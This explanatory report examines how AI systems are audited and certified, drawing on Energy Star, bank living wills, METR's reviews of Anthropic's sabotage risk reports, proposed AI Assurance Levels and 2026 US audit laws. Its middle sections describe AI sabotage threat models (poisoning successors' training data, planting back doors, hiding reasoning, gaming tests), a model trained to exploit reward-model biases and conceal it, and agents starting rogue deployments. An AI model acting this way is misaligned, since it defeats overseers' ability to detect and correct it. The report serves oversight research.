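# Auditing and certifying AI systems: institutional designs and their limits

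## How auditing and certification work, and how an institution can plan for its own failure

Auditing and certification let people rely on things they cannot inspect for themselves. A shopper cannot measure how much electricity a refrigerator will use over ten years, and a depositor cannot go through a bank's books, so somebody else checks and reports back. Artificial intelligence poses the same problem. The companies that train the most capable AI models publish their own safety rules and run their own tests, and hardly anyone outside can tell whether the rules are adequate or whether the companies follow them. Legislatures, researchers and some of the companies are now designing outside bodies to check. Similar bodies have existed in other industries for decades and have a record of failures.

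### Terms

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, complains that writers often use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and that the confusion causes practical problems. For example, red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to make it misbehave, can serve different aims. Discovering unforeseen harms needs a wide range of testers who are free to choose their own methods, while checking whether a particular safeguard holds may need specialists and an agreed definition of failure. Someone who orders "red teaming" without specifying the aim may well get the wrong kind of test.

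An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. An *audit* is a structured check of claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. An auditor may use evaluations, but may also read internal documents and interview staff. A *third party* is separate from the developer and its customer, and neither controls it. *Certification* is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard, and *accreditation* is formal recognition that a body is competent to audit or certify. An *assurance level* is a measure of how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion, given what the auditor saw and did. The proposed AI Assurance Levels would be a scale of such levels for AI developers.

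*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) draws the lines differently. Borrowing from accounting, it uses "audit" for a check on outcomes, mostly after release, while "assurance" also covers the process that produced them and runs throughout development. The distinction is useful whatever the terms, since a careful process can still produce a bad system and a careless one can produce a good test result. But the paper defines a third party more loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that includes someone on another team at the same company.

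### From the factory to the label

Outsiders need someone to check a product because its maker knows more about it than they do and gains from a good report. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how this kind of gap in knowledge affects the market for used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars would rather not sell at that price, so the market fills up with bad ones. A trustworthy inspector would help both buyers and honest sellers.

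Energy Star, the US government's voluntary label for energy-efficient products, shows what can happen when certification lacks independent checks. Until 2010 the programme mostly relied on manufacturers' own claims. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, invented four companies and twenty products, with fake data that met the requirements on paper. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), fifteen of the products won certification, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. A fake refrigerator appeared on the programme's website within 24 hours. Real businesses that wanted to buy products contacted two of the fake companies.

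The programme required independent verification for only four of the twenty products. The requirement worked in two of those cases because Energy Star itself had chosen the verifying firm. In another, the investigators got round it by declaring that their product met a safety standard for ozone. GAO did not examine the checks that officials said they ran on products already on sale, so its result applies only to initial certification, where the controls were very weak.

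The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed the rules that same year to require third-party certification, according to A2LA, an American accreditation body. A laboratory now measures a refrigerator's energy use. Energy Star's *Laboratory Resources* requires a laboratory that the EPA recognises, which can be either one accredited to an international standard for test laboratories or the manufacturer's own laboratory, working under a certifier's supervision. A certification body then reviews the results, and Energy Star's *Third-Party Certification* makes that review a condition of carrying the label.

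Energy Star's *Certification Body Resources* require certifiers themselves to be accredited to ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, by an accreditor that has signed an international recognition agreement. The government, at the end of this chain, sets the efficiency requirements and decides whose work to accept. That role is moving from the EPA to the Department of Energy. Bloomberg Government's *EPA's Popular Energy Star Program Moved to Energy Department* (2026) describes a March agreement to move the programme, and Freedman (2026), in *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*, found the two agencies still completing the transfer in September.

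### Assuming that the checker will be wrong

A longer chain makes errors less likely. It cannot rule them out, and the people at the far end may go on trusting a checker that has stopped deserving it. Some institutions therefore have rules that take error for granted and provide for it in advance. An institution designed to anticipate its own failure has four features:

1. Someone who does not depend on the checker is in a position to notice its errors.
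2. Someone can overrule the checker or remove it.
3. A single error does limited damage.
4. Errors lead to changes in the rules.

Energy Star now has some of each of these three features. In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the New World of ENERGY STAR* explains that laboratories periodically retest selected products. Competitors also have their own reasons to check each other's products, and even before 2010, complaints from rivals had led to an agreement between the Department of Energy and LG over how to test certain refrigerators. The government can disqualify a product that a certifier has passed. A wrong label wastes some of a household's electricity, and a stricter system followed the exposure of a weak one. Refrigerators provide this third feature almost automatically, but with aircraft or a powerful AI model, someone has to build it in.

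The philosopher Karl Popper made the political version of this argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Political theorists since Plato had asked who should rule. Popper asked instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. On this view, elections matter because they remove such rulers regularly and without violence, and the argument does not depend on voters being wise. In *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an essay for Der Spiegel, Popper added that a government has a strong reason to keep people content if they can throw it out, and loses that reason once it knows they cannot easily do so.

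Popper had a similar view of reform. He wanted governments to change one institution at a time and watch the effects, because nobody can work out which part of a sweeping change caused what. Changing one institution at a time also limits the damage from mistakes and makes it easier to learn from them.

Popper's case against proportional representation is less familiar and more awkward for auditing. He argued that voters can't hold any one party in a coalition responsible, so no party receives a clear verdict or has to learn from it. (The encyclopedia article objects that Popper ignored how often rival parties share power in the United States, which makes blame hard to assign in a two-party system too.) A chain of laboratory, certifier, accreditor and agency seems open to the same complaint, since each can blame the next. The comparison with voters is also imperfect, because voters live under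 the government they judge. The owner of a badly certified refrigerator may never find out that the certification was bad, and the power to remove bad checkers does little good until someone notices.

### Rules that expect revision

Popper said little about the institutional mechanisms. McCray, Oye and Petersen looked for them in US government in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010). They define planned adaptation as a prior commitment to re-examine an existing policy from scratch, together with a systematic effort to gather new facts for the re-examination. By 2016 the idea had its own conference, under the name "planned adaptive regulation", with sessions on self-driving cars and synthetic biology (IRGC, *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*, 2018).

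The survey began with 32 federal initiatives that supposedly revisited old rules. The researchers excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the initiatives had happened or had dealt with anything substantive. Six of those excluded were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other initiatives either changed rules without gathering evidence about their effects or gathered evidence without changing any rules. The highway safety agency, for instance, produced a series of studies of how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule. Five programmes remained, covering air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, and human and animal nutrition.

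Air pollution was the fullest example. Congress told the EPA to review its health standards every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and outside specialists scrutinise the summary before policy officials consider changing the limit. Congress also paid for ten years of research on airborne particles, timed to inform the coming reviews. The particle standard at first covered visible black smoke. As evidence accumulated that smaller particles do more harm, the agency shifted the limit to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5. It also missed the five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents sued.

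Two findings matter a good deal for anyone designing an AI auditor. All five programmes separated the people who assess the evidence from the people who decide on the rule, and the push for self-correction generally came from outside the agency, often from Congress. Officials had respectable reasons for reluctance: it is hard to enforce a rule that may soon change, reversals look weak, and reviews cost money. The researchers also suspected that regulated firms prefer a stable but poor rule to a better one that keeps changing. The survey was informal and covered only one country, so the count of five is weak statistical evidence. But if the count is even roughly right, we shouldn't expect an auditing body to adopt planned self-correction voluntarily.

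How much auditing and planning for failure can achieve depends partly on who is right in an old dispute in sociology. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and too fast for anyone to step in, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts. On this view, limiting the damage matters most, and an additional checker is one more part that can fail. The high-reliability school, which grew out of studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electric power, answered that some organisations run dangerous operations with remarkably few serious accidents, through training, redundancy and a habit of reporting small mistakes. This suggests that organisations can do much to prevent serious accidents by noticing errors and learning from them. A designer who cannot tell which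 view is right has reason to want measures that limit damage as well as ones that catch errors.

### Living wills

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires large banks to plan for their own collapse. These plans, usually called living wills, prepare for what the law firm Freshfields describes as rapid and orderly resolution in bankruptcy. The parent companies of the eight largest US banks file one every other year, alternating with separate plans for their deposit-taking subsidiaries, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the parents' plans and send back criticisms for the banks to address. The supervisors are in effect planning for their own failure too, because a plan is used only if years of supervision have not prevented the bank's collapse.

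On 22 May 2026 the two agencies reported no shortcomings in the latest plans from the eight, or in those of 56 foreign banks. Moore & Van Allen's *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar*, a law firm's commentary, says that in every earlier round at least some of the eight had received a shortcoming. The banks may have improved, but the firm also mentions a deregulatory mood and thin staffing at the agencies. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) also reports that four American banks had repaired weaknesses in their 2023 plans for derivatives. The law firm points out that the regulators cited the banks' own risk and audit departments when they accepted these repairs.

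Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, sits on the FDIC's board and abstained from its vote. In a statement from his office (OCC, 2026), he wrote that the failure of one of these banks will "almost certainly not" go according to its plan, and that the agencies had used feedback letters to impose binding requirements without public comment.

The first point is hard to dispute as a forecast, but it is a weaker objection to planning than it seems. Even if a plan gets the sequence of events wrong, preparing it can require a bank to find out which assets it could sell quickly and where it would get emergency cash. Banks have rehearsed faster asset sales and access to backup funding, and regulators expect to run more tests of such capabilities alongside the 2027 plans. Gould doubts that these tests add much either. None of the eight banks has gone bankrupt since the requirement began,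 so their plans have not been tried in a real collapse.

In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting the information in the separate subsidiary plans by more than half, S&P Global reported. The agency's chairman, Travis Hill, complained that lengthy narratives crowd out the information it would need in a crisis.

### Five questions

A checking body's founding documents often don't make clear whether it has the four features. Five more specific questions help, and they apply to both AI auditors and refrigerator certifiers.

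- *Who chooses and pays the checker?* An Energy Star manufacturer picks its own certifier and pays the fee, so a certifier with a reputation for severity risks losing customers. It is telling that GAO's investigators failed where the programme had picked the verifier.
- *What can the checker see?* With black-box access, a tester of an AI model can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access opens up the model's internals and its training. Staff inside the company usually see the most and are the least independent. Bogen also asks whether the developer controls which systems come under scrutiny, what questions the assessor may put and which findings become public.
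- *What may the checker conclude?* A compliance audit establishes whether an AI developer follows the law or its own safety rules. An adequacy assessment asks whether those rules, if followed, would reduce the risk enough. A developer can pass the first with rules that are far too weak. In the same way, "no shortcomings" in a living will does not mean that the bank would fail tidily.
- *Who checks the checker?* Accreditors and the government both audit Energy Star certifiers. In Europe, national authorities designate and monitor the "notified bodies" that assess certain products before sale. The arrangement is only as good as the overseer's willingness to withdraw a licence.
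- *What happens after an error?* Energy Star certifiers must report a certification error within two business days of discovering it, and a product that fails to meet the requirements faces disqualification. Beyond the single case, the question is who bears the loss, whether anyone looks for other errors of the same kind, and whether the rule that let the error through stays as it was.

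## Outside audits of frontier AI developers and the proposed assurance levels

In most outside testing of frontier AI models, the developer chooses whom to invite, decides how much to show them and often has a say in what they may publish.

A few organisations get early or confidential access. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research, a British group, tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Two government bodies also test models, sometimes before release: the UK AI Security Institute and a much smaller American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In 2026, the British institute found that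 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could carry out attacks on computer networks from start to finish (The Decoder, 2026). The institute expected this to threaten only weakly defended networks at first.

METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, although the companies let it use their models for free. Unlike an Energy Star certifier, it therefore has no paying customers who could go elsewhere, but it still depends on companies' cooperation for access to confidential information. Keeping that cooperation requires discretion, and METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

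*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes outside auditing of frontier AI as it stood in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Their contracts were confidential and varied between engagements, and companies sometimes used outside testers without naming them. Companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders reassess the risks.

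### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, distinguishes three functions of third-party assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means that an outsider examines the developer's own work. The outsider can rerun the developer's tests or assess whether they measure the right thing. For example, a hacking exercise might test real offensive skill or only a talent for puzzles. The outsider can also trace the whole argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. A reviewer who only traces the argument relies on documents that describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

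Robustness means that the outsider uses different methods to test whether the developer's conclusion still holds. This includes attacks on safeguards, such as those METR has made on the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for instance in fields where the relevant knowledge is classified. This may be valuable, but it is closer to contracting than to checking, since the outsider isn't there to judge the developer's claims.

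The Forum lets developers decide when to bring in an assessor and how much to show them. It presents outside assessment only as a complement to internal work.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the fullest public examples of confirmation. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covered nine ways this could happen, including a model poisoning its successors' training data or planting back doors in code. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

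METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the check worked. A small team received an unredacted draft on 20 August, along with a critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team and samples from earlier tests. METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous capability. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. METR had completed only one interview when it published its review in late October. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview can't establish much.

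The checklist turned up one error. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out while still having them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The company had misjudged its own training process, and there is no sign that anyone lied. A tester with only black-box access would have had little chance of discovering the error.

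METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. A draft of its review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, but the published version listed three significant and nine minor, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might act on misaligned goals almost automatically, without ever stating them in its reasoning. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the model. Anthropic read the review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, but did not change it.

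A second round followed in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted the conclusion, but raised two major objections. One was that Anthropic's behavioural tests might mean little if the model could recognise a test and behave accordingly. The other was that Anthropic had very little evidence of limits on what the model could do. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and it had followed up with those who first answered positively, which METR thought might have pressured them to change their answers.

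METR said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from the tests. This doubt is serious because clean test results are worth much less if the claim is false. METR added that it would have been less confident overall if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about the model, but an audit that relies on it cannot inform the decision to release the model.

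Anthropic could also veto the second review altogether. METR wants future agreements to allow only redacting sensitive information. The veto was less dangerous than it sounds, because METR was free throughout to tell people that a review was under way, and it would have looked bad if the review had then disappeared.

The harshest review came in May and covered a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) said that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of its staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.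 METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that the conclusion did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then.

So METR endorsed three conclusions in a row while growing more critical of the arguments for them. A reader who saw only the verdicts would miss most of what the reviews found. Outside review has also not become routine. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR did publish an assessment in October of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

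### An experiment on access

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested how much deeper access helps auditors by giving a model a hidden objective for them to find. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. One document might say that graders favor recipes containing chocolate, whatever the dish. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to avoid admitting it. The model also exploited biases that it had only read about and that training had never rewarded. The researchers therefore describe it as having an objective, to please the grader, and not just a collection of odd habits.

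Four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the training then had three days to investigate. Three teams had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that define it. They searched the training data, attacked the model with unusual prompts and used interpretability tools, which pick out concepts inside the network, and all three found the objective. The fourth team had only black-box access and did not find it.

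The result is in the expected direction, but it's weak evidence of how much access matters. Only one team lacked that access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which of the two an auditor needs. The training data also contained documents that more or less described the flaw, which the auditor of a real model can't count on.

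Anthropic cited this experiment in its 2025 sabotage report as evidence that its auditing methods work. METR thought the company was overstating the result. The planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, but METR was worried about rarer and subtler kinds of misalignment, about which the experiment provides little evidence.

### Auditing a company, not only a model

Miles Brundage and colleagues want audits that are much more ambitious than current practice. Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing. He says in *The Launch of AVERI* that the nonprofit plans some pilots but does not mainly intend to do the auditing itself. The paper's more than forty authors, who don't all endorse every claim in it, include staff of METR, Apollo Research and an insurance company that sells AI certification. Some of the people calling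 for audits would therefore be carrying them out.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Their main argument is that auditors should assess the company as a whole. An audit can be right about the thing it examined and still mislead people about the company's overall risk. They call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds:

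- *Portfolio blindness.* The auditor examines the best-known system and misses a riskier one. A company's public chatbot might be well controlled while its engineers use an internal model with wider permissions and fewer safeguards.
- *Configuration drift.* The company changes the system after the audit. The underlying model may be exactly the same, but engineers have connected it to a new tool or loosened a filter.
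- *Non-compositional safety.* Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. A model might refuse a harmful request in a single chat but complete it in pieces, as part of an agent that links many steps.
- *Boundary mismatch.* The auditor checks one line of defence while a more important one is weak. A company may guard its public service well and store its model weights badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards.

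To avoid these errors, an auditor would look at a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and how it uses that hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and how. For instance, unexplained use of computing power could reveal a training run the company had not mentioned.

METR's second review of Anthropic supports the argument. It recommended extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. The extent of monitoring greatly affects whether anyone would notice sabotage, and auditors could not have learned it by testing the model.

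A verdict on a company takes longer to reach and is harder to reproduce than a test result. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also objects that the paper combines two jobs. Generating facts, for example by trying to break into a company's servers, takes different skills from weighing existing evidence, and Shlegeris sees little reason for one organisation to do both. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the paper has a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors. That would keep the jobs separate as long as the lead auditor doesn't insist on doing everything.

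### The four assurance levels

Since few audits could examine everything, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, because an auditor could in principle conclude with very high assurance that its safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Can it rule out deception by the company? |
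|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Inputs and outputs of several versions of a system, including chains of thought; some safety filters switched off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red teaming; interviews with key staff | Possible already | No. Auditors take most company statements at face value. |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial ("grey-box") access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; computing records; safety documents; staff in several departments | Rerunning some of the company's own tests; checking that the audited model is the one in use; comparing written policy with actual decisions | Early to mid-2026 | No. Auditors can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. |
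| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full ("white-box") access to all models; training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen; study of the models' internals | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with large investments | Mostly. Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion between several parties, could still defeat it. |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's infrastructure; physical sites at short notice | Several independent audit teams; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with large investments | Yes, except for entirely new methods of evasion or unknown flaws in the cryptography. |

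The paper illustrates the levels with sample conclusions. At AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor might report that it reproduced the company's own capability tests and that the company followed its release rule. At AAL-3, the auditor could rule out secret training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 draws on arms control and is meant for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

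The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels might cost several million dollars a year. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible.

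Several proposed rules guard against audits that are wrong or out of date. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stopped holding. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst. People would have to observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and developer jobs in either direction. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The paper also calls for a public "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation.

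The lowest level, AAL-1, is probably the weakest part of the scheme. The paper counts METR's 2025 review among the first AAL-1 audits, and acknowledges that work at this level wouldn't qualify as an audit by some other industries' standards. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to disclose. A customer who hears that a company "passed an audit" is unlikely to know this, and the scale helps only if people learn to ask for the audit's level.

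### Whether anyone reached level 2

The authors expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. As of early December, nobody appears to have published an audit under that label. The closest is probably METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

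METR assessed the companies rather than particular models. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR asked whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it robust against serious countermeasures. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

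METR's pilot goes well beyond AAL-1 in access and scope, and it avoids portfolio blindness by covering internal models. But it falls short of AAL-2 in other respects. Its assessment window was four weeks, while AAL-2 takes months. AAL-2 also requires accredited auditors, and no accreditation scheme for them existed when the level was proposed. METR also writes that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

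Under the pilot's terms, no company could veto the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could leave silently until it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR flagged such omissions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

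METR acknowledged that depending on the companies' goodwill affected its report. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Both decisions are easy to defend, but together they prevent customers and regulators from using the report to find out which of the four companies is the most careless. The companies therefore have little reason to fear coming last.

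### Certification by insurers

Unlike an ordinary certifier, an insurer loses money when a product it approved goes wrong, which gives it a motive to certify carefully. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which former Anthropic staff helped to found, has built a business on this idea. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. According to the audit firm Schellman, the first accredited auditor for the standard, certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and the agents face new tests every quarter. Schellman collects evidence and writes reports. AIUC runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance.

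Quarterly testing is a sensible answer to configuration drift. But an insurer that also certifies products has an imperfect financial incentive to be strict. It can charge more to insure a risky product instead of refusing the certificate, and it has a reason to keep customers coming. Its losses also stop at the policy limit. It will care about a customer-service agent that issues wrongful refunds, but a catastrophe would cost far more than any policy pays, and the insurer has no financial reason to worry about the excess. Some insurers exclude AI-related harm from their policies altogether.

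AIUC-1 also applies at a different point in the supply chain, because it certifies agents, which businesses often build on a frontier developer's model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a business is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too. They expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models, which would give developers a commercial reason to give auditors access.

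### Private or government auditors

Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private organisations, both commercial and nonprofit. They argue that governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep pace with the technology. They also don't want a government that already regulates AI, and uses it for national security, to control auditing as well. Governments would set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that government testing has worked, in that British and American bodies found safety problems before release and developers fixed them.

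ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the American centre has a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April its director lost the job within days of getting it. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been standing in. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

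Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become the centre's informal supervisor, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar account in October from the news site The Information, which said three senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited the adviser and the director to help run the centre six months earlier.

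Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and neither contains an example of anyone altering a result. But as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders could not tell if someone did.

The centre's budget would limit what it could do in any case. At an estimated $1 million or more per AAL-2 audit, the whole budget would cover at most ten audits a year and no other work. The British figure suggests that the limit is more a political choice than an inherent constraint on government. It also weakens the general claim that governments can't build up expertise, at least for governments willing to pay for it.

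Private auditors are independent of the White House but still depend on developers' cooperation. METR declines the companies' money, yet it still chose its words partly to keep them cooperating. Government auditors wouldn't automatically avoid this problem, because the American centre's access has also rested on voluntary agreements with the companies. A legal right to enter and inspect would help both kinds of auditor, since a company could no longer respond to an unwelcome finding by refusing the next visit.

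## American audit laws, bills and pledges of 2026

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Developers cannot decline these audits, as they can METR's evaluations. The state Senate passed the act by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. The act also protects whistleblowers and covers the risks of models that a company uses only internally.

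California took a different approach in September with SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire one. A second law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors.

The most detailed design, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is still a bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July. It would require annual audits of large developers and continuous assessment of the largest by licensed IVOs. On 29 September, the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes a promise to hire external auditors.

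| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Voluntary pledge |
| Who needs an audit | Large frontier developers | Nobody | Compliance audit: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Adequacy assessment: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Six companies, by their own promise |
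| Who picks and pays | The developer must obtain the audit | Any developer that wants an audit | The developer, for both checks | The company |
| Conflict rules | Auditor must be an independent third party | No payment that depends on results; no control by the audited company | Compliance auditors: no payment that depends on results, and no financial stake in either direction. IVOs: independence from the AI industry, with details left to regulations | Auditor to be "independent" |
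| Access and publication | The act sets requirements for both | No right of access; IVOs report on their methods | Right to all reasonably necessary information; redacted reports public within 30 days | No dated commitment on either |
| Penalties | Civil penalties, but no private lawsuits under the act | An IVO can lose its designation | Developers: up to $1 million per violation per day. IVOs: loss of licence | None |
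| Dates | In force January 2027; audits from 2028 | Criteria for IVOs due by January 2028 | Compliance audit within a year of enactment; adequacy assessment within a year of the first suitable IVO licence | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |

### Following the rules and having good ones

The FRONTIER Act assigns compliance and adequacy to different checkers. A compliance auditor would report each year on whether a developer had "substantially complied" with its own frontier AI framework, and describe any important departures from it. The auditor would need relevant experience but no licence. For the very largest developers, an IVO would also judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

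Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards once a model can help a complete novice make a dangerous virus. If the model is already dangerous in the hands of a biology student, the developer can follow its rule and still be unprepared. An auditor checking only compliance would have nothing to report, but one assessing whether the rule is adequate should object to it.

This example somewhat overstates the gap, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. But most of the topics those requirements must cover are things for the developer to describe, such as its risk thresholds. Unless the department goes further, the developer would still choose those thresholds.

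The bill also defines how much risk reduction is enough. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is a cost-benefit test with no ceiling on the risk. On a simple reading, a model with a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people (100 expected deaths) would pass if it also sped up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives. An assessor who gives catastrophes extra weight could fail the same model, and the bill does not settle which reading is right.

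The test also requires an IVO to forecast benefits. An organisation that is good at breaking safeguards has no special skill at this, and the developer will usually have an optimistic forecast ready. More capable models probably bring larger benefits as well as larger risks, so a company could defend a more dangerous model by pointing to its benefits.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition does not cover slower social harms, such as the emotional dependence that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine.

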